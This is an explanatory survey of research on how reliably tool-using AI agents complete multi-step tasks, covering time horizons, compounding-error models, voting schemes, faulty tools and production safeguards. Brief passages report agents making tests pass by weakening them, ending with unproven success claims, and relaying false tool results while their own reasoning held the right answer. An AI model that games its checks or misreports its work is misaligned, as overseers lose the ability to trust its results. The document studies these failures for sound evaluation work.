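# What deployed AI agents show about reliability in multi-step tasks

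## How tool-using agents work and how their success is counted

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading what they return. On its own, a language model only produces text, but with tools it can search files, run programs, send emails or pay out refunds, and use the result of one action to choose the next. Since 2024, companies have used agents for software work and customer requests, and there is now a fair amount of evidence on how often agents complete long chains of actions correctly and how much people still have to supervise them. This evidence needs careful reading because "success" means different things in different parts of it.

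Definitions of "agent" vary. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is stricter. It separates agents from workflows, in which programmers fix the order of the model's calls in advance. An agent chooses its own path, so nobody knows beforehand how many steps it will take, and the guide warns that errors can compound along the way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use Claude, counts any AI system with tools that let it act, so its figures on agents probably include many fixed workflows.

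### From request to result

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The user types a request. Software on the user's machine adds it to a longer text, the prompt, which already contains general instructions, a list of the available tools and a description of the folder the agent is working in. The model reads the prompt and produces either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a request to outside software to do something such as run a command or edit a file. If the model produces a tool call, the software runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

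The model does not act directly on files or bank accounts. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, or the harness by many engineers, runs the tool calls, keeps the history and enforces the permissions. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the whole arrangement as model plus harness. The scaffold affects the score. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the results page of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, its staff choose and adjust a scaffold for each new model on a small set of practice tasks, then measure the model and scaffold together.

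A step is one pass of the loop, in which the model decides, acts and reads the result. It can contain several tool calls. The original documents use the word "turn" in two ways. Anthropic's developer guide uses it for a single step, while Bolin and Anthropic's usage study use it for the entire run from request to reply.

The prompt grows with every step, and a model can take in only so much text at once. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin points out, so Codex condenses the history when it gets too long. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does much the same, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a session may be lost. An agent late in a long task may therefore be working without a rule the user gave it at the start.

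### A bug fix and a refund

Anthropic's developer guide traces a short session in which the user asks Claude to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. In the first step, the model runs the project's tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads the program and its tests, which are in separate files. In the third, it edits the program and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth, it writes a one-line reply and the loop ends. A session at a company would usually also include submitting the change as a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code that a colleague reviews before merging it.

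Suppose a customer tells a shop that a kettle arrived broken. The agent identifies the customer, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, issues the refund and records the case. It runs the same loop as before with different tools. *Building effective agents* lists the usual ones, which let the agent read customer data, order history and help articles, issue refunds, and handle support tickets.

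| Task | Step | Can the company undo it? | When would an error show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Read the failing test | Nothing to undo | At the next test run |
| Bug fix | Find the file | Nothing to undo | At the next test run |
| Bug fix | Edit the file | Yes, from a saved copy | At the next test run |
| Bug fix | Run the tests | Usually nothing to undo | At once, for whatever the tests cover |
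| Bug fix | Submit the change | Yes, easily until someone merges it | When a colleague reviews it, or later in use |
| Refund | Identify the customer | Not if the agent has revealed private data | When somebody complains |
| Refund | Look up the order | Nothing to undo | At once if no such order exists, otherwise late |
| Refund | Check the policy | Nothing to undo | At an audit, if there is one |
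| Refund | Issue the refund | Only by getting the money back | At once if the payment fails, otherwise late |
| Refund | Record the case | Yes, by correcting the entry | When someone next opens the case |

File edits are easy to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it, and the user can restore the earlier version by pressing a key twice. Anthropic says this does not work for changes to remote systems such as databases and live deployments. It does not work for payments either.

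In its usage study, Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls made through its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models, and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Because this is a share of calls, the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher. If the average task took fifty calls, as many as two in five tasks could include one.

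The difference in feedback probably matters more than the difference in how easily mistakes can be undone. A wrong edit to auth.ts makes a test fail within moments, and the failure message goes into the prompt, where the model can use it. In the refund case, every tool call can report success even when the task goes wrong. If the shop has two customers named Maria Lopez and the agent picks the wrong one, the order lookup and the payment still go through and the record looks complete, because no tool checks whether the shop owed that customer a refund.

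Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and *Building effective agents* still recommends having a person check whether a change suits the wider system. A model can also make a test pass by weakening it. METR searches its agents' runs for tricks like this, first with software and then with human reviewers, and rescores the runs where it finds them. A run ends when the model stops calling tools or when the run reaches a cap on steps or spending, and neither shows that the task was completed. A closing message that reports success isn't proof either, because the same model wrote it.

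### People in the loop

A human in the loop is a person who approves, checks or can stop the agent's work. The term covers quite different roles. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks the user before each file edit and each command. In its automatic mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky, whether or not the user is watching.

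An intervention is a correction, an answer or a takeover by a person while the agent is working. The model often receives it as more text in the prompt. For example, when a user refuses a tool call, the model receives the refusal in place of the tool's output and typically tries another way. Interventions make successes hard to count. If a developer steps in twice before the tests pass, the agent did not do the task alone, but many records would show only that the task was completed.

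Anthropic estimated that 73% of API tool calls had a human in the loop. It treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude, which did the classification, sometimes identified human involvement when there was none. But a customer's staff may also review the work afterwards, which Anthropic can't observe.

### Capability and reliability

An agent is capable of a task if it can succeed at it at all. Its reliability is how dependably it does the right thing over repeated and varied use. An average success rate can hide this difference. For example, two agents might each succeed in half of their attempts at refund cases. The first gets the same half right every time and always fails on the others, such as gift cards and foreign orders, so the shop can send those to its staff and leave the rest to the agent. The second has an even chance of success on every case, so the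 shop cannot let it handle any of them unsupervised, even though it is capable of them all.

Retrying would help the second agent, provided there is a way to tell which attempt worked, such as a test suite for code. But an agent that retries a refund may issue it twice.

Real agents seem to fall between these two. On software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

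### The time horizon

The most widely cited measure of what agents can do is METR's time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate such as 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks, from picking out a file by its name (seconds) to speeding up a trading program (eight hours). They had professionals with about five years' experience on average do most of the tasks against the clock, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For a minority of tasks they had to estimate it. Then they ran each agent about eight times on every task, scored the results automatically and fitted a curve:

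p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time a person needs for the task. The function σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. So p is 50% when t equals h, which is called the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs or how long anyone can safely leave it alone. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR had estimated the 50% horizon of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, at nearly five hours. Anthropic's study reports that the median run in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand went past roughly 42 minutes. Anthropic says the two measures are not directly comparable, because the horizon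 describes task difficulty, while the run lengths describe elapsed time in sessions where users interrupt and the agent stops to ask questions.

Many short tasks do not add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, a service agent that handles ten thousand refunds in a week has done a task of a few minutes ten thousand times. Its record is strong evidence of how reliable it is, but very weak evidence of its horizon.

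The person whose time defines a task's length is closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to someone who knows the project. When METR tried agents on its own internal code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that counts as two hours might take an insider about 7 to 24 minutes.

The choice of 50% matters a great deal for deployment. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the fitted curve held at higher success rates, a fivefold gap at 80% would imply a gap of about two hundredfold at 99%, and an agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 35 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, and this extrapolated figure deserves little trust. Measuring a 99% horizon properly would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could swing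 the result. But a shop that uses an agent to issue refunds needs to know which tasks it can do almost without failure, and nobody has measured that well.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) estimates that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen.

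Long tasks are also scarce. In January 2026 METR raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

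### Benchmarks, usage records and incident reports

Time horizons are measured using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a known scoring method. A benchmark can show how often an agent succeeds in repeated runs under the same conditions and whether a new model does better than an old one, but not how the agent would do on messier work, where people interrupt and real money is at stake. METR found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

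Usage records come from real products and can be very large. Anthropic based one later study on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Such records show what people delegate to agents, how long they let them run and when they step in. They are much weaker evidence of whether the work was right, because the company often has only the transcript and another model to grade it. Users also choose what to delegate, presumably favouring tasks they expect to go well, so a high success rate may partly reflect their judgement.

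An incident report is an account that a company or user publishes after an agent has done damage. A good one can show step by step how the failure happened and which safeguard was missing. A failure rate cannot be calculated from these reports, because nobody publishes the sessions that went without incident and companies have reasons not to disclose some of the failures.

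## Why errors build up over a chain of steps, and when they do not

An agent that gets nearly every step right can still fail most of its long tasks, because each step is another chance to go wrong. This effect is called compounding. A simple formula describes it, but how well the formula fits real agents depends on whether its assumptions hold. Researchers have now tested most of those assumptions.

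### Independent steps

Suppose a task takes n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and no step affects any other. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting all n right is p^n. With 20 steps at 95% each, that is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the formula to find how many steps an agent can chain before its chance of success falls to a given level s. With a success rate of p per step, that number is n = ln s / ln p. For a 50% chance of success, the chain can be 69 steps long at 99% per step and 693 steps long at 99.9%. The gain of less than one percentage point would barely show up in a test of single steps, but it makes the chain about ten times as long.

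The formula assumes that p is the same at every step, that the steps are independent, and that a single error makes the task fail. The last assumption is the easiest to relax. If an agent makes errors on 5% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of them, only 0.5% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and the agent completes a 20-step task about 90% of the time (0.995^20). An agent that gets 99% of its steps right but never notices its mistakes would complete the same task 82% of the time.

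Checking partway through a task also saves work. Suppose a perfect check at the end shows whether all 20 steps went right, and the agent starts over if they did not. It needs 1/0.36 attempts on average, or about 56 steps. With a second perfect check after step 10, the agent redoes only the half that failed. Each half succeeds about 60% of the time, so it takes 10/0.6 steps on average, or just under 17, and the two halves together take about 33. With a check after every step, the total would be about 21.

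This only works if the checks are right and the agent can safely repeat the steps, as it often can when fixing a bug but not when issuing a refund.

Inferring the per-step success rate p from an overall success rate is also risky. Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026), in *When Agents Fail to Act*, ran older models on 1,980 synthetic invoice tasks. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 99.3% of them in 8.6 steps on average, which would imply a p of about 99.92%. But the 99.3% includes any tasks in which the agent made errors and then repaired them. A small model, Qwen2.5 7B, succeeded on 57% and averaged 20.7 steps, and its logs show that it often went round in loops. Its extra steps were partly a result of its errors, so counting them as additional chances to fail would get the causation backwards.

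### The half-life model

Steps vary in size and are hard to compare between agents, so the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), measured task length by how long the task takes a human, as METR does. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that if it has succeeded so far, its chance of failing in the next minute of human task time is the same throughout the task.

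This is p^n again, with minutes in place of steps. If the agent survives each minute with probability p, it survives t minutes with probability p^t. Call the length at which this equals one half T50. Then p = 2^(−1/T50), and the chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

An agent's 50% time horizon (T50), the task length at which it succeeds half the time, behaves like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This is Ord's explanation for why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice.

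The model also fixes the ratios between horizons. Setting S(t) equal to a success rate s gives t = T50 · log2(1/s), where T50 is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 (0.0145) of it.

The half-life model predicts that 80% horizons are about three times shorter than 50% horizons, but measured gaps are mostly wider. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter. The comparison is noisy, though. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ord used METR's 2025 figures of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, while *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's March 2026 figures of about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. The half-life model's prediction, about a third, lies between the two. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one fitting mistake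 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and that the results are becoming more sensitive to modelling choices.

Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant when k is 1, as in the half-life model, and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

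The choice of curve matters most far from the 50% horizon, as this calculation for an agent with a two-hour horizon shows:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | 39 minutes | 1 minute 44 seconds | 6% |
| METR's logistic curve, with a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons | 24 minutes | 35 seconds | 23% |
| Weibull curve with k = 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds | 20% |

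If either the logistic or the Weibull curve is right, the half-life model therefore underestimates success on long tasks and overestimates it on short ones. Those two curves fit METR's data about equally well. But in Hamilton's fits, their estimates of the 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, differ by a factor of 20. Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

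### What a falling curve can hide

A k below 1 can come from mixing tasks with different hazards, even if the hazard is constant within each task. Each point on the curve comes from different tasks, so the curve can't show that agents get safer as they work through a task. Suppose that half of all tasks, whatever their length, have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of eight hours. Overall success would be 58% on one-hour tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks. If all tasks instead had the same half-life, and success on one-hour tasks were still 58%, it would be 34% on two-hour tasks and 12% on four-hour tasks.

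Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, falling, constant and rising hazards can all produce the same METR curve. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much of the variation lies between tasks. Zhao used such runs to reanalyse METR's data. None of the main analyses showed a falling hazard, and the results for the five leading models in METR's older data set pointed to a rising one.

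Even that result assumes that the opening of a long task is no harder than a short task. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of arithmetic in which each value depends on the one before. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 such chains in a 24-step version and in a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, with eight attempts at each version. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but in 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on its first 48 steps when the task ran to 96.

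Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens (word fragments) for Qwen3-8B. These are small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the effect may be larger or smaller in agents. But if agents behave the same way, a value of p measured on short tasks is too high for long ones.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether p stays constant within a run. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, saw its accuracy on the whole task fall below 50% within 15 turns.

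Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still nearly perfect, so the length of the text did little to hurt their accuracy. Their accuracy fell as the number of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it, which makes some sense, since models learn in training to continue a text in the way it has been going.

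Qwen3 models that wrote out their thinking before each answer were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, or that the models may benefit from starting their reasoning afresh each turn, because the software deletes the thinking from earlier turns. Other remedies were less effective. Prompts telling models to check their earlier answers used up space and introduced new arithmetic mistakes. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this is possible only when the older turns no longer matter.

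Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single reply. When asked to add up a whole list this way, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432. DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning first, could handle no more than six.

Newer models still get worse as chains grow. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event sets off the next. At 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, scored about a fifth as high as on short chains. GPT-6 Astra held up best in the Codex scaffold. In *KellyBench* (2026), where models manage a betting fund over a football season, one model wrote three separate critiques that correctly identified why it was losing, but did not act on them. Another identified its command as broken but kept sending it unchanged.

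These tests did not insert errors into the history, so they can't separate self-conditioning from the greater difficulty of long tasks. They suggest, however, that more reasoning does not always help. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests choices whose consequences appear only later in the work, moving GPT-5.6 Sol from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points.

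### Small subtasks and voting

If long histories cause errors, one solution is to run each step without the history. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The paper's system, MAKER, used a fresh call to a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, for every move. Each call received the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position.

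MAKER asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, the votes are independent and there is only one rival answer, the chance that the right answer wins with a lead of k is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With an error rate of one in a thousand per move, a single pass through the puzzle would have practically no chance of success. Accepting a move only when it leads by three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a billion per move. That gives a 99.9% chance of getting all million moves right, and MAKER did solve the puzzle without an error. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead.

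Independence between votes was hard to achieve. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the software accepted rambling replies and repaired badly formatted ones. MAKER therefore discarded any reply that broke the format or ran past 750 tokens, on the theory that these faults were signs of confused reasoning. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, where the history stayed in the prompt, majority voting brought only marginal gains, perhaps because the votes tended to be wrong together.

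Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy in advance, and every move had exactly one right answer. Little office work is like that. A current agent with a code tool wouldn't need the votes for this puzzle either, because an ordinary program can solve it, as they acknowledge.

Later work gives some support to the broader idea of starting afresh. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate returned to roughly that of a short task. But somebody has to supply that correct value, and in most work, handoffs between agents also introduce errors. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) examined 1,642 records of several agents working together and found agents at cross purposes in 53.3% of them. The rate was nearly the same for two systems, MetaGPT, with a median of four handoffs per task, and ChatDev, with 14,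 so the number of handoffs alone does not explain it.

### False results from tools

Errors can also come from tools rather than the model. When a tool returns something false, the loop adds it to the prompt as though it were an observation. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools: web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They ran each tool normally, then changed only the part of its output that mattered for the answer, and counted how often the agent passed the false version on to the user.

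When the falsehoods were plausible, agents adopted 68.0% of the false search results, 40.1% of the false summaries and 35.5% of the false calculations. One such falsehood named a former German chancellor instead of the current one. Gaps in the models' knowledge explain only part of this, because they still gave the false search result 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without any tool. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after a search. Some agents even adopted absurd results, such as the number 11 as the chancellor's name.

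Newer and larger models did only slightly better. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted roughly half of the plausible false search results. Some models expressed doubt about the result in their written reasoning and even gave the correct answer there, but their replies to the user still contained the false one, usually without a warning.

Yang and colleagues fixed one false answer per question, so a second search would have tended to confirm it. This probably made the test harsher than ordinary searching. The adoption rates also do not measure how often real tools are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that one lookup in 50 returned a plausible falsehood and agents adopted 68% of these falsehoods. About 1.4% of lookups would then introduce a false value, and 24% of tasks with 20 lookups would contain at least one. When six models had to retrieve a fact and then calculate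 with it, corrupting both tools cut their accuracy from over 98% to between 20% and 26%.

Of the remedies Yang and colleagues tested, telling agents to verify what their tools return worked best overall. It made agents less likely to accept wrong results with each of the three tools, and largely preserved accuracy when the tools were right. Labelling a search result as unreliable helped somewhat, and the additional training they tried helped little. But a prompt can't give an agent an independent source to check against. If the shop's database holds the wrong delivery date, an agent that checks it twice will read the same date twice, and three agents that vote on the answer will agree on that date.

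### Correct tools and wrong answers

Agents can also fail when every tool works. Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, connected six models to software that rates the condition of a metal-welding machine from its sensor readings. Typical questions were which of eight welds showed the most wear, or which was the first the software did not rate as new. The correct answer was the one that followed from the software's outputs, so the software's mistakes did not count against the agent.

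Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each got all 18 attempts right, while the older gpt-4.1 got 7 of 18 right (39%). Even a perfect score over 18 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of about 15%.

In a separate audit of 72 attempts, Ajenifujah and colleagues traced all 15 failures to how the agent had used its tools. Some agents never looked at the weld that decided the answer. Others invented arguments for a tool that takes none, received error messages, and answered anyway. One tool always reads whichever weld the agent loaded last, but some agents loaded all eight welds at once and then named the first on the list. Presumably every reading came from the same weld, producing an eight-way tie, which the instructions said to break by list order.

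In that last case, every call can succeed and the answer looks well founded. Several of the failures recurred when Ajenifujah and colleagues repeated the task, so a vote among the runs might have confirmed them.

### Where the formula is too gloomy and where it is too hopeful

Many errors do no lasting harm. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 36.9% of successful research runs, all of which would be failures under p^n. *MASIF* (2026), a study of hidden errors in multi-agent systems, found that agents corrected 20.3% of them themselves and worked around another 14.3%. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an early GPT-4 agent, which tended to repeat failed actions.

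The formula also underestimates how many tasks an agent completes when errors cluster on certain tasks. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work out sales tax, makes this point about chains of decisions that share the same hard cases. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of its 20-step tasks and 90% of steps right on the other half. It averages 95% per step, but completes 56% of tasks instead of the 36% given by the formula.

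An error can be repaired only if somebody notices it, and this is why the formula overestimates reliability on long tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded handovers or actions between the original error and its first visible symptom. In Magentic-One, one of the systems it examined, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error that the agents never used. Automatic checkers also do worse on long runs. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models asked to find the first error in an agent's run were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate on the longest quarter of runs.

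An agent fixing a bug with good tests therefore has a fair chance of succeeding more often than p^n, because it soon learns of its errors and can try again. An agent that refunds the wrong Maria Lopez gets no such warning. For long refund cases, even p^n may be too high if the company measured p on short ones, where the agent had less to read and fewer earlier mistakes to build on.

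## A survey of 86 agent systems in use

Companies that deployed agents in 2025 mostly kept the chains of steps short. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked the people who build such systems how far they let the agents run and how they check the results. They did not measure how often the agents succeeded, so their study is evidence of what companies do to make agents dependable enough to use, and only indirectly of how dependable the agents are.

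From April to November 2025, researchers interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, 14 in full use and six in final pilots. They also ran an online survey from late July to late October and received 306 valid responses. The main results use the 86 responses that described a system in production, meaning its intended users work with it in live operation, or in a pilot with a limited group. Every question was optional, so most figures are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

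| Finding | Share | Answers behind it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most ten steps before it needs a person's input | 68% | 41 of 60 survey answers |
| It runs at most four | 47% | 28 of 60 survey answers |
| It follows a predefined workflow | 80% | 16 of 20 interviewed teams |
| People help evaluate its output | 74% | 23 of 31 survey answers |
| Another model helps evaluate its output | 52% | 16 of 31 survey answers |
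| The team has no benchmark set | 75% | 15 of 20 interviewed teams |
| "Core technical" problems matter most | 38% | 11 of 29 survey answers |

Pan and colleagues recruited at agent-themed events, several of them at Berkeley, and through professional networks and social media, so the 60 people who answered the question about steps were not a random sample. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share behind the 68% could lie anywhere between about 56% and 79%. The researchers wanted working systems, so abandoned projects are largely missing. The survey and the interviews also seem to have reached different groups, since 61% of survey respondents used an outside framework to build their agent, compared with three of the 20 interviewed teams.

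### What the answers mean

Pan and colleagues asked how many "steps or cycles" can run before the system needs user input. An agent that looks up two documents, answers and waits for the next question would count as "four or fewer", even though nobody corrected it. Some of the 68% must therefore reflect short tasks rather than close supervision. They also count a model call and a tool call as separate steps, so ten steps may be only about five passes through the agent's loop.

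Respondents decided for themselves what to call an agent. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had set the order of the work in advance. Many of these systems would be workflows rather than agents under the stricter definition in Anthropic's guide.

The 74% covers manual methods ranging from expert review to deliberate attempts to break the system. Respondents ticked every method that gave them confidence in their system's output, so a tick does not mean that a person checks each result. In seven of the 20 interview cases, a second model scores the agent's answers during operation. Teams that use this method typically accept answers with high enough scores and send the rest to human experts, who also check a sample of the accepted ones, for instance 5%. If 1% of 10,000 accepted answers were wrong, a 5% sample would catch about five of the 100 mistakes.

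Reliability was part of the leading development problem in the survey, but the category that 11 of 29 respondents put first also included scalability, speed and computing resources. The interviews are stronger evidence, because teams kept returning to the difficulty of getting correct output and of knowing when they had it.

### Three agents at work

One AI agent used in insurance supports nurses who handle authorisations. Pan and colleagues describe a simplified version of it to protect the company's identity. In that version, the agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each stage, and in the last one it can decide that a case needs a person. But it cannot reorder or skip stages, and each stage has to produce a specified kind of output.

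This fixed sequence prevents errors such as approving a treatment without checking the policy, but it doesn't prevent wrong results within a stage. If the coverage lookup returns the wrong policy, the later stages use it. An agent that overlooks a risk may also fail to flag the case for review. The developers discover these mistakes slowly, through financial losses or delayed approvals.

Incident-response agents work on failures in a company's computer systems. One such agent gathers evidence from the affected systems, works out a likely cause, writes a bug report and proposes a plan. An engineer then decides what to run, and the agent cannot change the live system itself. A wrong diagnosis wastes some of the engineer's time, or a good deal more if the engineer believes it.

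A third agent moves old code to a newer software version. It makes and tests its changes in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the real environment. The code goes into use only after it passes automated checks, so software does much of the checking that an engineer does in the incident case.

Pan and colleagues found four kinds of restriction across the interview cases:

| Restriction | Teams | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
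|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | 6 | The agent changing live data or systems | A person acts on a wrong recommendation |
| Sandbox or simulation | 3 | Untested changes reaching the live system | A change passes the tests and is still wrong |
| Wrapper interface, a layer of approved functions between agent and live tools | 1 | Calls to anything the team left out | A permitted call with the wrong details |
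| The user's own access rights | 1 | The agent opening what the user may not | Conflicting permissions let the agent through |

These measures limit the damage a mistake can do and shift the burden from getting every step right to checking the final output, but they don't make the model more accurate. Short runs help by leaving fewer steps over which errors can compound, but only if the person who takes over after step four notices what has gone wrong.

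*RecSys Factory* (Ao, 2026) describes an agent platform that follows the same pattern. It ran for 78 days in three recommendation businesses at the Chinese company Tencent. Its agents make choices only at set points inside fixed pipelines, and each choice has to take a prescribed form. Developers' notes on past pitfalls feed a store of 400 warnings. Ao's estimate of the time saved rests on his own recollection, so the platform is better evidence of how engineers build such systems than of how well the systems work.

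### Why a better model can break a working system

Most of the interviewed teams used the strongest models they could get. Some kept an old model running alongside its successor because their scaffolds and tests depended on how the old model behaved, and switching suddenly might have made the output worse.

Developers tune a prompt to a particular model, so changing the model can cause problems. Prompts grow as teams add rules and exceptions, and four of the 33 systems with data on prompt length had prompts of more than 10,000 tokens. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing company AI systems, warns that a newer model may follow some instructions more strictly, apply safety rules more aggressively or read an ambiguous phrase differently. Suppose a shop's prompt tells its agent to confirm the customer's address before any refund, and the old model sensibly skipped this when the refund went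 back to a card. A new model that follows instructions more strictly will ask every customer who wants a refund to confirm their address, which makes the service worse.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how often an upgrade makes a model worse on individual items. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 benchmark questions, 50 times each, changing only the model. They counted an item as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on 300 instruction-following prompts rose by 1.9 points, but while 34 prompts became reliably better, 25 became reliably worse.

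The next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, lowered the score on the same prompts by 3.9 points, but by only 0.04 points when the scoring program ignored small differences in format. A human reader would hardly notice these differences, but a program that expects an exact format may reject the reply. Fixed workflows are especially vulnerable because each stage uses the previous stage's output.

Xu and Wu tested single replies without tools, and they chose benchmarks that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed. An upgrade could break a much smaller share of a company's own cases than in these tests, or a larger share if one request requires several model calls.

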